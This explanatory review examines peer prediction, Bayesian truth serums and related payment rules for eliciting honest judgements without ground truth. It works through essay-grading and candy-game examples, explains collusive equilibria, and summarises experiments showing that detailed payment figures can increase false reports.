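# Do payments for honest answers work on real participants? The evidence on peer prediction, truth serums and peer grading

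## Paying for honest answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for judgements that nobody can check. A typical case is essay grading in a large course, where a grader is paid to report whether an essay is good and no teacher will read it. Each rule bases the payment on how the grader's report relates to other graders' reports, and under stated assumptions an honest report earns the most on average. Economists and computer scientists have proposed such rules for product reviews, sensitive surveys, long-range forecasts and labelling data for machine learning. Their proofs concern idealised participants, so experiments are needed to test whether the payments make real people more honest or more careful.

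The usual alternative is flat pay, the same fee whatever the grader reports. Reading the essay may take twenty minutes and writing "good" takes a second, so a grader who cares only about money skips the reading. Flat pay gives no reason for honesty either. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which introduced peer prediction, points out that raters whose pay does not depend on their reports are indifferent between all possible reports. The paper treats effort and honesty as separate problems, since a rater who has looked carefully may still misreport out of kindness or fear of retaliation. It illustrates the effort problem with an anecdote from Slashdot, a news site where users earned "karma" points for rating comments. Staff there noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments. Still, many people give feedback unprompted. In a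 large sample from 1999, eBay users left feedback on more than half of transactions.

When the truth comes out later, participants can be paid by a scoring rule, a formula that pays for a probability forecast once the outcome is known. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow can be paid once the day's weather is known. A scoring rule is proper if the honest forecast earns the most on average. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, Lehmann (2025) recommends scoring against the truth wherever it is available, because honesty then earns the most on average whatever other participants report. In theory, even a modest chance that somebody will check an answer is enough to make honesty the best choice.

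But scoring rules and prediction markets both need an outcome that can be observed. Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025), in *Follow the money, not the majority*, call this a fundamental limit of both methods. Miller and colleagues list several cases where there is no usable outcome. There may be no fact to compare with, as with the quality of an essay. The fact may be private, like how often somebody's car breaks down. It may lie too far in the future, or depend on the report itself. For example, a committee member with a veto can always make a negative verdict on an applicant come true. Lehmann adds that some outcomes wipe out the reward. An expert who is paid only if a firm survives does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy.

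### One example and the terms it needs

Peer prediction uses another person's report in place of the missing outcome. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with products, but their numbers also work for essays. Suppose half the essays in a course are good, and a careful grader likes 85 per cent of good essays and 45 per cent of weak ones. The grader's impression after reading is a *private signal*, something one participant has observed and others cannot see. Before reading, each grader puts the chance that a colleague will like the essay at 65 per cent. Liking the essay raises that estimate to 71 per cent, and disliking it lowers it to 54 per cent. The *common prior* is the assumption that all graders start with the same beliefs and differ only in their private signals.

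Under output agreement, each grader earns a dollar for matching a colleague's report. A grader who disliked the essay still thinks the colleague probably liked it. If the colleague is honest, reporting "bad" earns 46 cents on average and reporting "good" earns 54. The scheme is therefore not *incentive-compatible*, which would require honest reporting to maximise expected payment under the scheme's assumptions.

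An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by being the only one to change strategy. If all graders write "good" on every essay, they collect the dollar every time, and a grader who alone writes something else gets nothing, so this is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is uninformative because the reports do not depend on what the graders have read.

Miller and colleagues fix the payment by treating each report as a forecast of the colleague's report. A report of "good" counts as forecasting a 71 per cent chance that the colleague says "good", a report of "bad" counts as forecasting a 54 per cent chance, and a proper scoring rule sets the pay. A grader who disliked the essay now does best by saying so, provided the colleague is honest. The Bayesian truth serum, introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec 2004), achieves a similar result by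 paying for answers that are more common than participants collectively predicted. This result also assumes that the other participants are honest.

### Five premises between the theorem and the behaviour

Even when honesty is an equilibrium, five premises have to hold before we can conclude that people answer honestly and that the payment is worth making.

1. Participants see which report pays best, or believe someone who tells them.
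2. They expect others to be honest and do not settle together on something that pays more.
3. Their private signal changes what they expect others to say in the way the formula assumes.
4. The payment outweighs the cost of effort and any outside interest.
5. The result is better than flat pay or spot checks would give.

Miller and colleagues foresaw problems with the first four. They argued that raters need not do the mathematics themselves as long as they trust the organiser to do it properly. Because few raters would be willing or able to verify the proofs, they suggested that outside experts or auditors vouch for the system. Even then, an honest rater will sometimes lose through bad luck and may blame the loss on having been honest. The difficulty extends beyond peer prediction. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed experimental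 tests of payments for stated beliefs and concluded that the most popular payment schemes discourage truthful answers, although in theory they should encourage them.

It is hard to make participants expect honesty from one another. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) observe that graders can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical slips at a glance. They could all mark by those features and agree almost perfectly without reading the argument. Some newer rules make honesty pay better than blanket answers such as "always good", but Gao and colleagues prove that no general-purpose rule can guarantee that honesty pays everyone best when such easily seen features exist and nobody checks reports against the truth. Miller and colleagues were less worried about collusion. If other raters fund each rater's bonus, the group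 as a whole cannot gain by colluding, and an organiser can also wait until all the reports are in before pairing raters at random.

The premise about private signals can fail when a grader's starting beliefs differ from those the rule assumes. Suppose one grader in the essay example believes that only a fifth of the essays are good. After liking an essay, this grader puts the chance that a colleague likes it at 58 per cent. That is nearer to the 54 per cent that the rule attaches to "bad" than to the 71 per cent that it attaches to "good", so the grader earns more by reporting "bad" about an essay that he or she liked. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, call the dependence on shared starting beliefs a significant obstacle to using the method. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information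 Monotonicity*, give two main reasons why organisations seldom use peer prediction: the organiser has to know those beliefs, and other equilibria may pay as much as honesty or more. Miller and colleagues proposed letting raters state their starting beliefs before they see the product. That would deal with the pessimistic grader, but it would require a second question and a longer explanation.

Reading the essay can earn a grader very little extra. Suppose payments follow the logarithmic scoring rule, one of three standard formulas, scaled to run from nothing to a dollar. With the original numbers, a grader who reads and reports honestly averages about 68 cents if colleagues do the same, while one who writes "good" without reading averages 65 cents. In theory, multiplying every payment by the same factor solves this, because honesty remains optimal and the extra pay for reading grows. Miller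 and colleagues show that a large enough factor also outweighs a bribe or a friendship of known value. But in this example, a grader who values the reading time at one dollar needs payments that range from nothing to about $37. The payments could be smaller if graders agreed with each other more often.

The proofs also usually assume that each extra point of score is worth the same to a participant. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that without this assumption, honesty may no longer be an equilibrium. This matters in practice because most of the experiments in Lehmann's review gave a fixed bonus to the top scorers, for example the best third, so extra points mattered only near the cut-off.

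The last premise is Lehmann's argument that payment methods should be compared with simply asking people, unpaid or for a flat fee, because researchers do that when they cannot verify answers, and it mostly works. A complicated payment can do worse, because it may confuse people, encourage collusion or weaken their own wish to be accurate. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which found that complex incentive-compatible methods did not always produce better data than asking with no incentive.

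Spot checks are another alternative where a trusted judge can examine a few cases. The organiser verifies a random sample of reports and pays accordingly. Gao and colleagues compared two such schemes for a course with teaching assistants. Both pay for agreement with an assistant's grade where there is one. Otherwise, one pays a constant sum and the other uses peer prediction. They proved that the constant-sum scheme needs fewer checks, for every applicable peer-prediction rule they knew of, but their model lets graders choose only between high and low effort. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) qualifies that result. It cites earlier work with finer gradations of effort, in which peer-prediction scores tracked effort about as well as spot checks on 20 per cent of tasks, provided participants were already working reasonably hard. The paper's own model assumes honest reporting,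 so it applies only to effort.

### Changed answers and more accurate answers

An experiment can show that a payment changed people's answers without showing that the new answers are truer. Research on sensitive surveys faces a similar problem. People tend to under-report shoplifting or tax evasion, so researchers have often assumed that a method is better if it yields more admissions. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested that assumption on about 6,500 online workers who had a chance to cheat at dice for a two-dollar bonus. They compared ways of asking and did not pay for honesty, but the same reasoning applies to payments.

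One of their formats was the crosswise model, in which respondents say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. In a game where about 25 per cent of players cheated, the estimate was below 5 per cent with direct questions and about 15 per cent with the crosswise model. Part of that increase came from misclassifying honest players, which the usual shortcut of treating a higher figure as more accurate would miss. The admission rate among cheaters rose from 10 per cent to almost 30, but about 10 per cent of the people who had not cheated were now also classified as cheaters. Because honest players were the large majority, the format classified people no more accurately than the direct question did.

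Researchers still dispute how bad the crosswise model is. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* (2020) confirmed the false admissions but also found them under direct questioning, and the crosswise model did better when both false admissions and false denials were counted. The systematic review *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* reports that 17 of the 39 studies that applied the "more is better" shortcut concluded that a higher estimate is not always better.

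Studies of payments run into the same problem. If a truth serum leads more people to admit to misconduct, and nobody has a record of what they did, the extra admissions could be honest or mistaken. Lehmann therefore doesn't count such surveys as evidence on whether the payments work. He also rejects evidence from applying a new rule to answers people gave for other reasons, because high scores on those answers don't show how people would behave once the rule sets their pay. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) is a recent example of this practice. It presents a new rule for rankings and tests it on simulated participants and on an existing set of people's sushi preferences. Honest simulated rankings earn more than random ones, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how real people would behave if the rule set their pay.

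Lehmann calls the evidence for these payment rules "sparse and weak", and so does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business. He mostly blames their complexity, since a payment rule that participants don't understand gives them no incentive to answer honestly. He also notes six times that a study's participants barely outperformed guessing, so paying for honesty could do little to improve accuracy.

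Even so, several experiments since 2010 report gains, including fewer claims to recognise made-up names, better forecasts and more effort spent gathering information. Some of these gains were measured against a known truth, so they cannot be dismissed as mere changes in answers. The cause is less clear, because many of the experiments never explained how the payment worked and only told participants that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann finds that this assurance works, and concludes that the results are evidence for the assurance and that the formula behind it is still largely untested.

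## How the payment rules work

A Halloween game from *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) shows how the main rules work and where they differ. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B, but they don't know which it is. In a type A house, 20 per cent of the sweets are M&Ms, and in a type B house, 70 per cent are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet at random. A clown then asks every child which sweet it was and pays each child according to the answers. The sweet stands for a participant's private signal, and the clown stands for an organiser who cannot check it.

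All the calculations start from what one child can infer about another child's sweet. Before looking, a child puts the chance that another child holds M&Ms at 45 per cent, halfway between the 20 per cent for a type A house and the 70 per cent for type B. Finding M&Ms raises the chance that the house is type B from 50 per cent to 0.35/0.45, or 78 per cent. The chance that another child holds M&Ms is then 0.222 × 0.2 + 0.778 × 0.7 = 0.589. Finding gummy bears lowers the chance of type B to 0.15/0.55, or 27 per cent, and the chance that another child holds M&Ms becomes 0.727 × 0.2 + 0.273 × 0.7 = 0.336.

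### Output agreement

Lehmann traces output agreement to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two players describe the same image and score when their words match. The designers banned some words and re-paired players for each image to make collusion harder.

In the candy game, where each match pays a dollar, a child expects to earn more by being honest, provided the other child is honest too. A child with M&Ms expects 59 cents for saying so and 41 cents for claiming gummy bears. A child with gummy bears expects 66 cents for the truth and 34 cents for the lie. Honesty pays more because each child thinks the other most likely has the same sweet. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) calls such beliefs self-dominating. They are plausible when two people count the customers in the same restaurant at the same moment, but much less so when a buyer gets a faulty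 copy of a well-reviewed product, because that buyer may still think that most other buyers are satisfied.

The rule also punishes expertise. In Lehmann's example, a participant recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx but expects 80 per cent of the others to write "lynx" and only 5 per cent to write "Iberian lynx". The participant can then expect to earn an average of 80 cents for "lynx" and 5 cents for the more precise answer. Lehmann concludes that output agreement is a game of guessing the majority opinion and can collect common knowledge at most. Reciprocal scoring, which compares the median forecasts of two groups, is a later variant of the same idea.

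Output agreement is the easiest rule for participants to understand, because they can see which answers are paid. It also doesn't require a common prior. But it does require self-dominating beliefs, meaning that each participant thinks a peer's most likely honest answer is the same as their own. Participants can also earn every reward by all giving the same answer to every question, as the essay graders did.

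### Peer prediction

Peer prediction changes the amounts, so that honesty can be the best reply even for somebody who expects to be in the minority. Gao, Mao and colleagues used these payments in one version of the candy game:

| | Other child says "M&Ms" | Other child says "gummy bears" |
|---|---|---|
| **Child says "M&Ms"** | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| **Child says "gummy bears"** | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the other child is honest, a child with M&Ms expects 0.589 × 1.50 + 0.411 × 0.10 = $0.92 for saying so and 0.589 × 0.30 + 0.411 × 1.20 = $0.67 for claiming gummy bears. A child with gummy bears expects $0.90 for telling the truth and $0.57 for lying. Each child therefore does best by being honest when the other is honest. Since 45 per cent of the sweets are M&Ms on average, an honest child earns about 0.45 × 0.92 + 0.55 × 0.90 = $0.91.

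There are two ways to find such payments. Miller and colleagues take them from a proper scoring rule, as in the essay example. Under the logarithmic rule, the grader who disliked the essay expects a score of −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for hiding it. Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing the comparison. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) instead uses a computer to search for payments under which the honest report earns more on average for every possible signal. In one example, customers rate a plumber they expect to do good work three times in four. A customer earns $2.62 if they and the customer they are matched with both report bad work, $1.54 if both report good work, and nothing if their reports differ. Whether the work was good or bad, the customer expects to earn a dollar more by reporting honestly than by lying.

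As the table shows, both schemes can pay participants more for all giving the same answer than for being honest. If all the children say "M&Ms" regardless of what they hold, each earns $1.50, well above the $0.91 for honesty. A child who then answers differently gets 30 cents, so this is an equilibrium, and nearly half of the groups of online workers who played the game ended up in it. Everyone saying "gummy bears" is also an equilibrium, and pays $1.20. Plumbing customers who all complain earn $2.62 each, against about $1.40 for honest customers. Jurca and Faltings had shown in earlier work that when there are two possible answers and each report is compared with one other, some dishonest equilibrium always pays more than the honest one. This happens because identical reports always match, while honest reports sometimes differ, since even a good plumber sometimes does a bad job.

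Their remedy is to compare each report with several others and pay the most for agreeing with nearly all of them. In a four-player version of the candy game, a child who says "M&Ms" earns $1.50 if exactly two of the other three say it too, but only 15 cents if all three do. Children in unanimous groups then earn 15 cents each, while those in honest groups earn about 50. But a child with gummy bears now expects to earn 39 cents by telling the truth and 37 by lying, so that child has almost no incentive left to be honest.

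Peer prediction depends most on the assumption that private signals change people's expectations as the formula predicts. With the payments in the table, answering "M&Ms" pays more on average if the chance that the other child will say "M&Ms" is above 48 per cent. The rule works because the two honest estimates of that chance, 34 and 59 per cent, fall on either side of this threshold. A child with unusual starting beliefs can end up on the wrong side of it, like the pessimistic essay grader.

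Extra knowledge about the peer causes a similar problem. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grant panel who has some idea what the panel's computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the organiser asks only for the economist's own opinion, the economist may shift it towards theirs. Miller and colleagues suggest asking about each discipline separately, so that the economist reports everything relevant to predicting the next report.

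Here too, the effort of looking at the sweet earns a child only about 11 cents more than always saying "gummy bears" when peers answer honestly. Larger payments would reward effort more, but they would also increase the risk for participants who dislike it. Miller and colleagues propose paying such people in lottery tickets, so that a better score means a better chance of a fixed prize.

### The Bayesian truth serum

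With Prelec's truth serum, the organiser does not need to know what participants believe at the start. Each participant gives an answer and predicts what share of participants will give each answer. These predictions reveal the shared beliefs that Miller and colleagues had to assume or estimate.

The score is the sum of two parts. The information score rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted. This score is the natural logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its predicted share, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose that 30 per cent of participants answer "yes" and that everyone predicted 20 per cent would. Answering "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. Answering "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, even though "no" is the more common answer.

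The prediction score rewards accuracy on the second question. For each possible answer, the organiser divides the participant's predicted share by the actual share, takes the logarithm, and multiplies it by the actual share, then adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero and anything else scores less. In the example, everyone gets 0.30 × ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.80/0.70) = −0.03. People who answered "yes" have a total score of 0.38, and people who answered "no" have −0.16.

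People should expect their own answer to be surprisingly common because they treat their own signal as evidence about other people's. In a large group of honest children, those with M&Ms predict that 59 per cent of the group holds M&Ms, and those with gummy bears predict 34 per cent. The group's collective prediction falls between the two, so a child with M&Ms thinks it is too low. That child expects an information score of 0.12 for telling the truth and −0.29 for lying. A child with gummy bears expects 0.08 for telling the truth and −0.37 for lying.

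This rule still requires participants to have a common prior, although the organiser doesn't need to know it. Lehmann points out that each participant's two answers imply a prior, so researchers could check whether participants start from the same beliefs, but he found no study that reported doing so. The second question and the logarithms make the rule much harder to understand than output agreement. Choice-matching and peer betting are later designs that aim for a similar effect with simpler payments.

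The serum also doesn't punish collusion. If the two parts of the score have equal weight, the average score in a large group is zero whatever people answer. People who all answer "yes" and predict a unanimous "yes" each score exactly zero, so they do as well as an honest group does on average. Prelec proved that honesty earns at least as high an expected information score as any other equilibrium. But Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that other equilibria may tie with it and that the proof requires an infinite number of participants.

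In a small group, the rule can reward lying. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three participants. One of them has a "high" signal and thinks each of the others has a 76 per cent chance of having one too. The "actual share" in the formula is based on only one other person's report, which the formula smooths to one-third or two-thirds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Even if that person reports "high", two-thirds is less than the 76 per cent that he or she predicts, so "high" looks surprisingly rare. The first participant expects a score of −0.45 for reporting the signal honestly and 0.30 for lying about it. The number of participants the rule needs depends on their starting beliefs, which the organiser doesn't know. Predictions of exactly 0 or 100 per cent can also push a score down without limit.

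### The robust version for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes changed the rule so that it works for yes-or-no answers in any group of at least three. They kept the two questions but replaced the logarithms with the quadratic scoring rule, under which a forecast that gives "yes" a probability of y earns 2y − y² if the answer is "yes" and 1 − y² if it is "no". For each participant, the organiser picks two others, a reference who supplies a prediction and a peer whose answer is being forecast. The organiser then calculates the payment in four steps.

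1. Take the reference's prediction, y, and let δ be the smaller of y and 1 − y.
2. If the participant answered "yes", adjust the prediction up to y + δ. If the participant answered "no", adjust it down to y − δ.
3. Score the adjusted prediction against the peer's answer with the quadratic rule.
4. Add the quadratic score of the participant's own prediction.

Suppose a child has M&Ms and their reference predicts 34 per cent. Answering "M&Ms" doubles that prediction to 67 per cent, and answering "gummy bears" cuts it to zero. Only a child with gummy bears would honestly predict 34 per cent, so a child who knew this would weigh the reference's gummy bears against their own M&Ms and put the chance that the peer holds M&Ms at 48 per cent. Under the quadratic rule, though not the logarithmic rule, the closer forecast always earns more on average. Since 67 is closer to 48 than zero is, "M&Ms" is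 the better answer. If the peer does say "M&Ms", the adjusted prediction earns 0.89 and the child's own prediction of 59 per cent earns 0.83, a total of 1.72.

The child doesn't know what the reference will predict, but honesty also earns more in the other case. Averaged over both cases, the adjusted prediction earns a child with M&Ms 0.68 for the truth and 0.53 for a lie. A child with gummy bears earns 0.71 for the truth and 0.59 for a lie.

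This version doesn't need a large crowd, and its scores always lie between 0 and 2. It still assumes a common prior, and it is no easier to explain because it involves two questions with an adjustment in between. Witkowski and Parkes also designed a related rule that doesn't assume a common prior. It asks people what they expect both before and after they receive their signal, so it suits product reviews but not opinion polls, where people have already formed their opinions.

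Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that participants can earn the maximum by colluding to give the same report whatever they observed. If every child says "M&Ms" and predicts 100 per cent, each gets the full 2 points, while honest children average about 1.47. Witkowski and Parkes partly solve this for groups of four or more. The organiser leaves out one randomly chosen participant, runs the rule on the rest with a fixed budget, and gives the excluded person whatever is left over. The group's total is then the same in every equilibrium, so the group gains nothing by colluding, but it doesn't earn more by being honest either.

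### Rules that use several tasks

With a single essay, an organiser cannot tell whether two graders agree because both read it or because both always write "good". Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays graders for agreeing on an essay they both graded, but subtracts the agreement expected from how often each gives each answer on other essays. They designed it for work where people form a judgement only if they make an effort, and they model a grader who makes no effort as tossing a coin.

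A simple way to do the subtraction is to draw two more tasks at random. The participant gains a point for matching the peer on the shared task, and loses a point if the participant's report on one of the extra tasks matches the peer's report on the other. Suppose the children visit many houses. Two honest children who visit the same house hold the same sweet 63 per cent of the time, and their sweets from different houses match 50.5 per cent of the time, so honest children earn an average of 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125 points. Children who always say "M&Ms" gain a point on the shared house and lose it on the other two, so they earn nothing. Children who toss coins match half the time in both comparisons, so they also earn nothing on average.

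With more than two possible answers, requiring exact matches can be too strict. When one grader finds an essay excellent, a colleague may be more likely to call it good as well as more likely to call it excellent. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) introduced *correlated agreement*, which counts two answers as agreeing whenever they occur together on the same task more often than they would by chance. In the candy game, both children hold M&Ms in 26.5 per cent of visits, against 20.25 per cent if their sweets were unrelated, so that pair counts as agreement. M&Ms paired with gummy bears don't count, because that pair occurs less often than it would by chance. The rest of the formula is unchanged, and *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) gives the version with two other randomly drawn tasks.

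Shnayder and colleagues proved that no equilibrium pays more than honesty under this rule, and that answering without looking always pays strictly less. The organiser has to know which pairs of answers go together, but not how strongly. They also give a version that learns the pairs from a large number of reports, but it makes honesty only approximately optimal. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is guaranteed to be strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of agreement with all the others. For example, if "excellent" and "good" both go with "excellent" and "good" and against "poor", a grader loses no pay by writing one instead of the other.

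These rules relax two premises. The organiser needs to know much less about what participants believe, and participants gain nothing by settling on a constant answer. The rules also reward effort more directly, since someone who answers by tossing a coin earns nothing. But the tasks have to be alike before anyone looks at them, so that agreement on other tasks is a fair measure of agreement by chance. Each participant also has to do several tasks, which rules out a one-question survey. The subtraction removes only agreement unrelated to the particular task, so graders who all mark by length still get paid, because essays differ in length.

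### The peer truth serum

The peer truth serum, proposed by Faltings and colleagues, is still a simple matching rule, but it pays more for a match on a rare answer. The organiser publishes a running tally of past reports, and a match pays one divided by the answer's share of the tally. Subtracting one from every payment makes blind guessing earn zero on average.

If past reports are 45 per cent M&Ms and 55 per cent gummy bears, then before the subtraction a match on "M&Ms" pays 1/0.45 = 2.22 and a match on "gummy bears" pays 1/0.55 = 1.82. A child with M&Ms expects 0.589 × 2.22 = 1.31 for telling the truth and 0.411 × 1.82 = 0.75 for lying. A child with gummy bears expects 1.21 for telling the truth and 0.75 for lying. A child who doesn't look expects 1 from either answer, so guessing earns nothing on average after the subtraction.

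The formula also rewards honesty from a grader who disliked an essay that most colleagues probably liked. About 65 per cent of reports are "good", so a match on "good" pays little. This grader is still more likely to get a match by reporting "good", but reporting "bad" earns about 1.3 on average, compared with 0.8 for "good".

For honesty, it is therefore enough that a participant's observation raises their estimate of how common that answer is by a larger factor than their estimate for any other answer. They no longer need to think their own observation is the most common one. Faltings and colleagues call this the self-predicting condition. When there are only two possible answers, the condition holds whenever one person's observation makes others more likely to have observed the same thing. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* classes the rule as a generalisation of output agreement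 with a weaker assumption.

The rule also assumes less about how people learn. Peer prediction and Prelec's truth serum require everyone with the same signal to reach the same conclusion, and Faltings and colleagues know of no setting where that is reasonable. Their rule lets people give their own observation as much or as little weight as they like, within the self-predicting condition. But everyone must still start from beliefs close to the published tally. Early on, when the tally contains few reports, participants may have information that it doesn't reflect. For example, people who can see smoke from a fire will not trust last week's pollution readings. The rule then needs further assumptions, and its guarantees are weaker.

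### Why other equilibria remain

Some of these rules pay participants poorly in uninformative equilibria, but none eliminates those equilibria. If all the other participants ignore their signals, one participant's signal gives no clue to what they will report. Since payment depends only on reports, that participant's best report is the same whatever the signal. The participants are then in effect playing an ordinary game without private information. John Nash proved that every such game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random. That equilibrium is uninformative because nobody's report depends on a signal. The argument applies to any rule with a finite list of possible reports and no outside check.

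Changing the payments only changes what the uninformative equilibrium looks like. Gao, Mao and colleagues tried a four-player rule under which unanimity is never an equilibrium, but it still had equilibria in which three players always say "M&Ms" and the fourth always says "gummy bears", or the reverse. They note that no four-player rule of this type can eliminate both unanimity and these three-to-one splits.

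Relabelled reports are a separate problem. If every child names the sweet they did not receive, the reports are as informative as honest ones, but only to a reader who knows about the swap. The table gives average pay in the candy game when all children use the same strategy.

| Rule | Honest | Always "M&Ms" | Always the other sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement, $1 per match | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
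| Peer prediction, two-player payments | 0.91 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| Bayesian truth serum, large group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | 1.47 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Several tasks | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Peer truth serum, after subtracting 1 | 0.25 | 1.22, falling to 0 as the tally adjusts | 0.29, falling to 0.25 |

Only the rule with several tasks pays less, from the start, for a blanket answer than for honesty, and even that rule pays the same when everyone reports the opposite signal as when everyone reports honestly. When the two signals are equally common, swapped reports have exactly the same statistical pattern as honest ones, so any formula that uses only the reports must pay them equally.

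When one signal is more common than the other, an organiser who knows that can detect a swap. Kong and colleagues used this fact, a specially chosen scoring rule and slightly modified payments to design a version of peer prediction for two-answer questions in which honesty pays strictly more than every other equilibrium. The organiser must still know the participants' shared beliefs, a requirement that the truth serums were designed to remove. The other equilibria also remain, so participants have to recognise that honesty pays more and expect one another to choose it.

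Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium of their rule if each task has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted person who reports truthfully and judges better than a coin toss. The organiser doesn't need to know who that person is.

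## Do participants understand the payments?

Peer-based rules are a poor place to start testing whether participants see that honest answers pay best, because someone who misreports may understand the formula but expect the others to lie. This problem doesn't arise when the organiser knows the outcome, because honesty is then best whatever anyone else does.

### Paying in chances to win

Economists often pay for stated beliefs with the *binarized scoring rule*, which Hossain and Okui introduced in 2013. Under older rules that pay in money, people who dislike risk can even out their possible payments by reporting a probability closer to 50 per cent than the one they believe. The binarized rule was meant to fix this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, much like the lottery tickets that Miller and colleagues proposed for peer prediction. Because the only possible results are winning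 and not winning, attitudes to risk should not matter.

Suppose a participant reports a probability q that an event will happen. The chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)² if it happens and 1 − q² if it does not. For someone who believes that the true probability is p, the overall chance of winning is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when the report equals the belief, so an honest report gives the best chance of winning. But a report that is ten percentage points off lowers that chance by only one percentage point.

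The table shows the payments for a participant who knows that an urn has an 80 per cent chance of being red.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

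Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, used this rule with undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters picked a red or a blue urn at random and asked participants for the chance that it was red. The screen had already shown them this chance, for example "eight in ten", so an honest participant only had to repeat it. The prize was $8.

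The experiment had five versions, with about 60 students in each. All participants were told that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else participants learned about the payment. In the next table, a report is false if it differed at all from the chance on the screen.

| Information beyond the assurance | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% | Reports shifted towards 50% in those rounds |
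|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Description of the procedure, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Chances earned, shown after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| The same: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% |
| Full figures and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Full figures | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |

Participants with the full figures, who saw their chances of winning for every report they considered, gave nearly twice as many false reports as those who had only the assurance. The average false report was off by 17 points, too much to be a small slip. Only 15 per cent of the students with full figures were honest in all ten rounds, compared with half of those with no figures.

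The payment figures may explain the misreporting. Moving from 80 to 70 per cent lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue, which looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. One student explained that staying at 50–50 gave a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Dislike of risk does not seem to be the cause, because the experimenters measured students' attitudes to risk separately and found that they did not predict who misreported.

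The calculator showed participants the overall chance of winning for any combination of belief and report, so they didn't have to do the weighting themselves. It helped somewhat, mainly by removing the pull towards 50 per cent. Comparing the versions, Danz and colleagues attribute about 38 per cent of the false reports under full figures to the task itself, 25 per cent to failures to combine the two chances, and the remaining 37 per cent to other features of the incentives, such as a wish to hedge. These shares are rough because they come from subtracting the averages of groups of about 60 people.

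The version with feedback after each round is harder to interpret. False reports became more common as participants learned what they had earned, which fits the general finding. However, in the last two rounds most false reports moved away from 50 per cent, towards the nearer extreme. This may be because the feedback covered only the urn that had been selected. That was usually the likelier urn, and in that case a more extreme report earns more. So the evidence that showing participants the figures leads to false reports is stronger than the evidence that it always moves reports towards the centre.

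Nobody needs to be paid to repeat a number, so incentives may matter more when the answer takes some thought. To check this, the experimenters also asked for new estimates after participants had seen balls drawn from the urn. When the correct answer was well away from 50 per cent, 11.6 per cent of the answers from participants given the full figures were still exactly 50 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent of the answers from those given only the assurance.

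The distortion can also change what a study concludes. Niederle and Vesterlund found in 2007 that men were more willing than women to enter an arithmetic tournament, partly because the men were more confident. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with 142 students. When participants were given only the assurance, men put their chance of coming first in a group of four about 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. When participants were given the full figures, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. A researcher who had explained the payment in full would have concluded that confidence played no part in men's greater willingness to enter.

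### Behavioral incentive compatibility

Danz and colleagues argue that a payment should have *behavioral incentive compatibility*, meaning that it is incentive-compatible in practice as well as in theory. They propose two minimum conditions. Telling participants about the incentives should make their reports more truthful, and most people who choose among the payments alone should pick the one that is best in theory. In their 2024 survey of such experiments, they call tests of behaviour within the payment scheme "indirect" and tests of responses to the incentives alone "direct".

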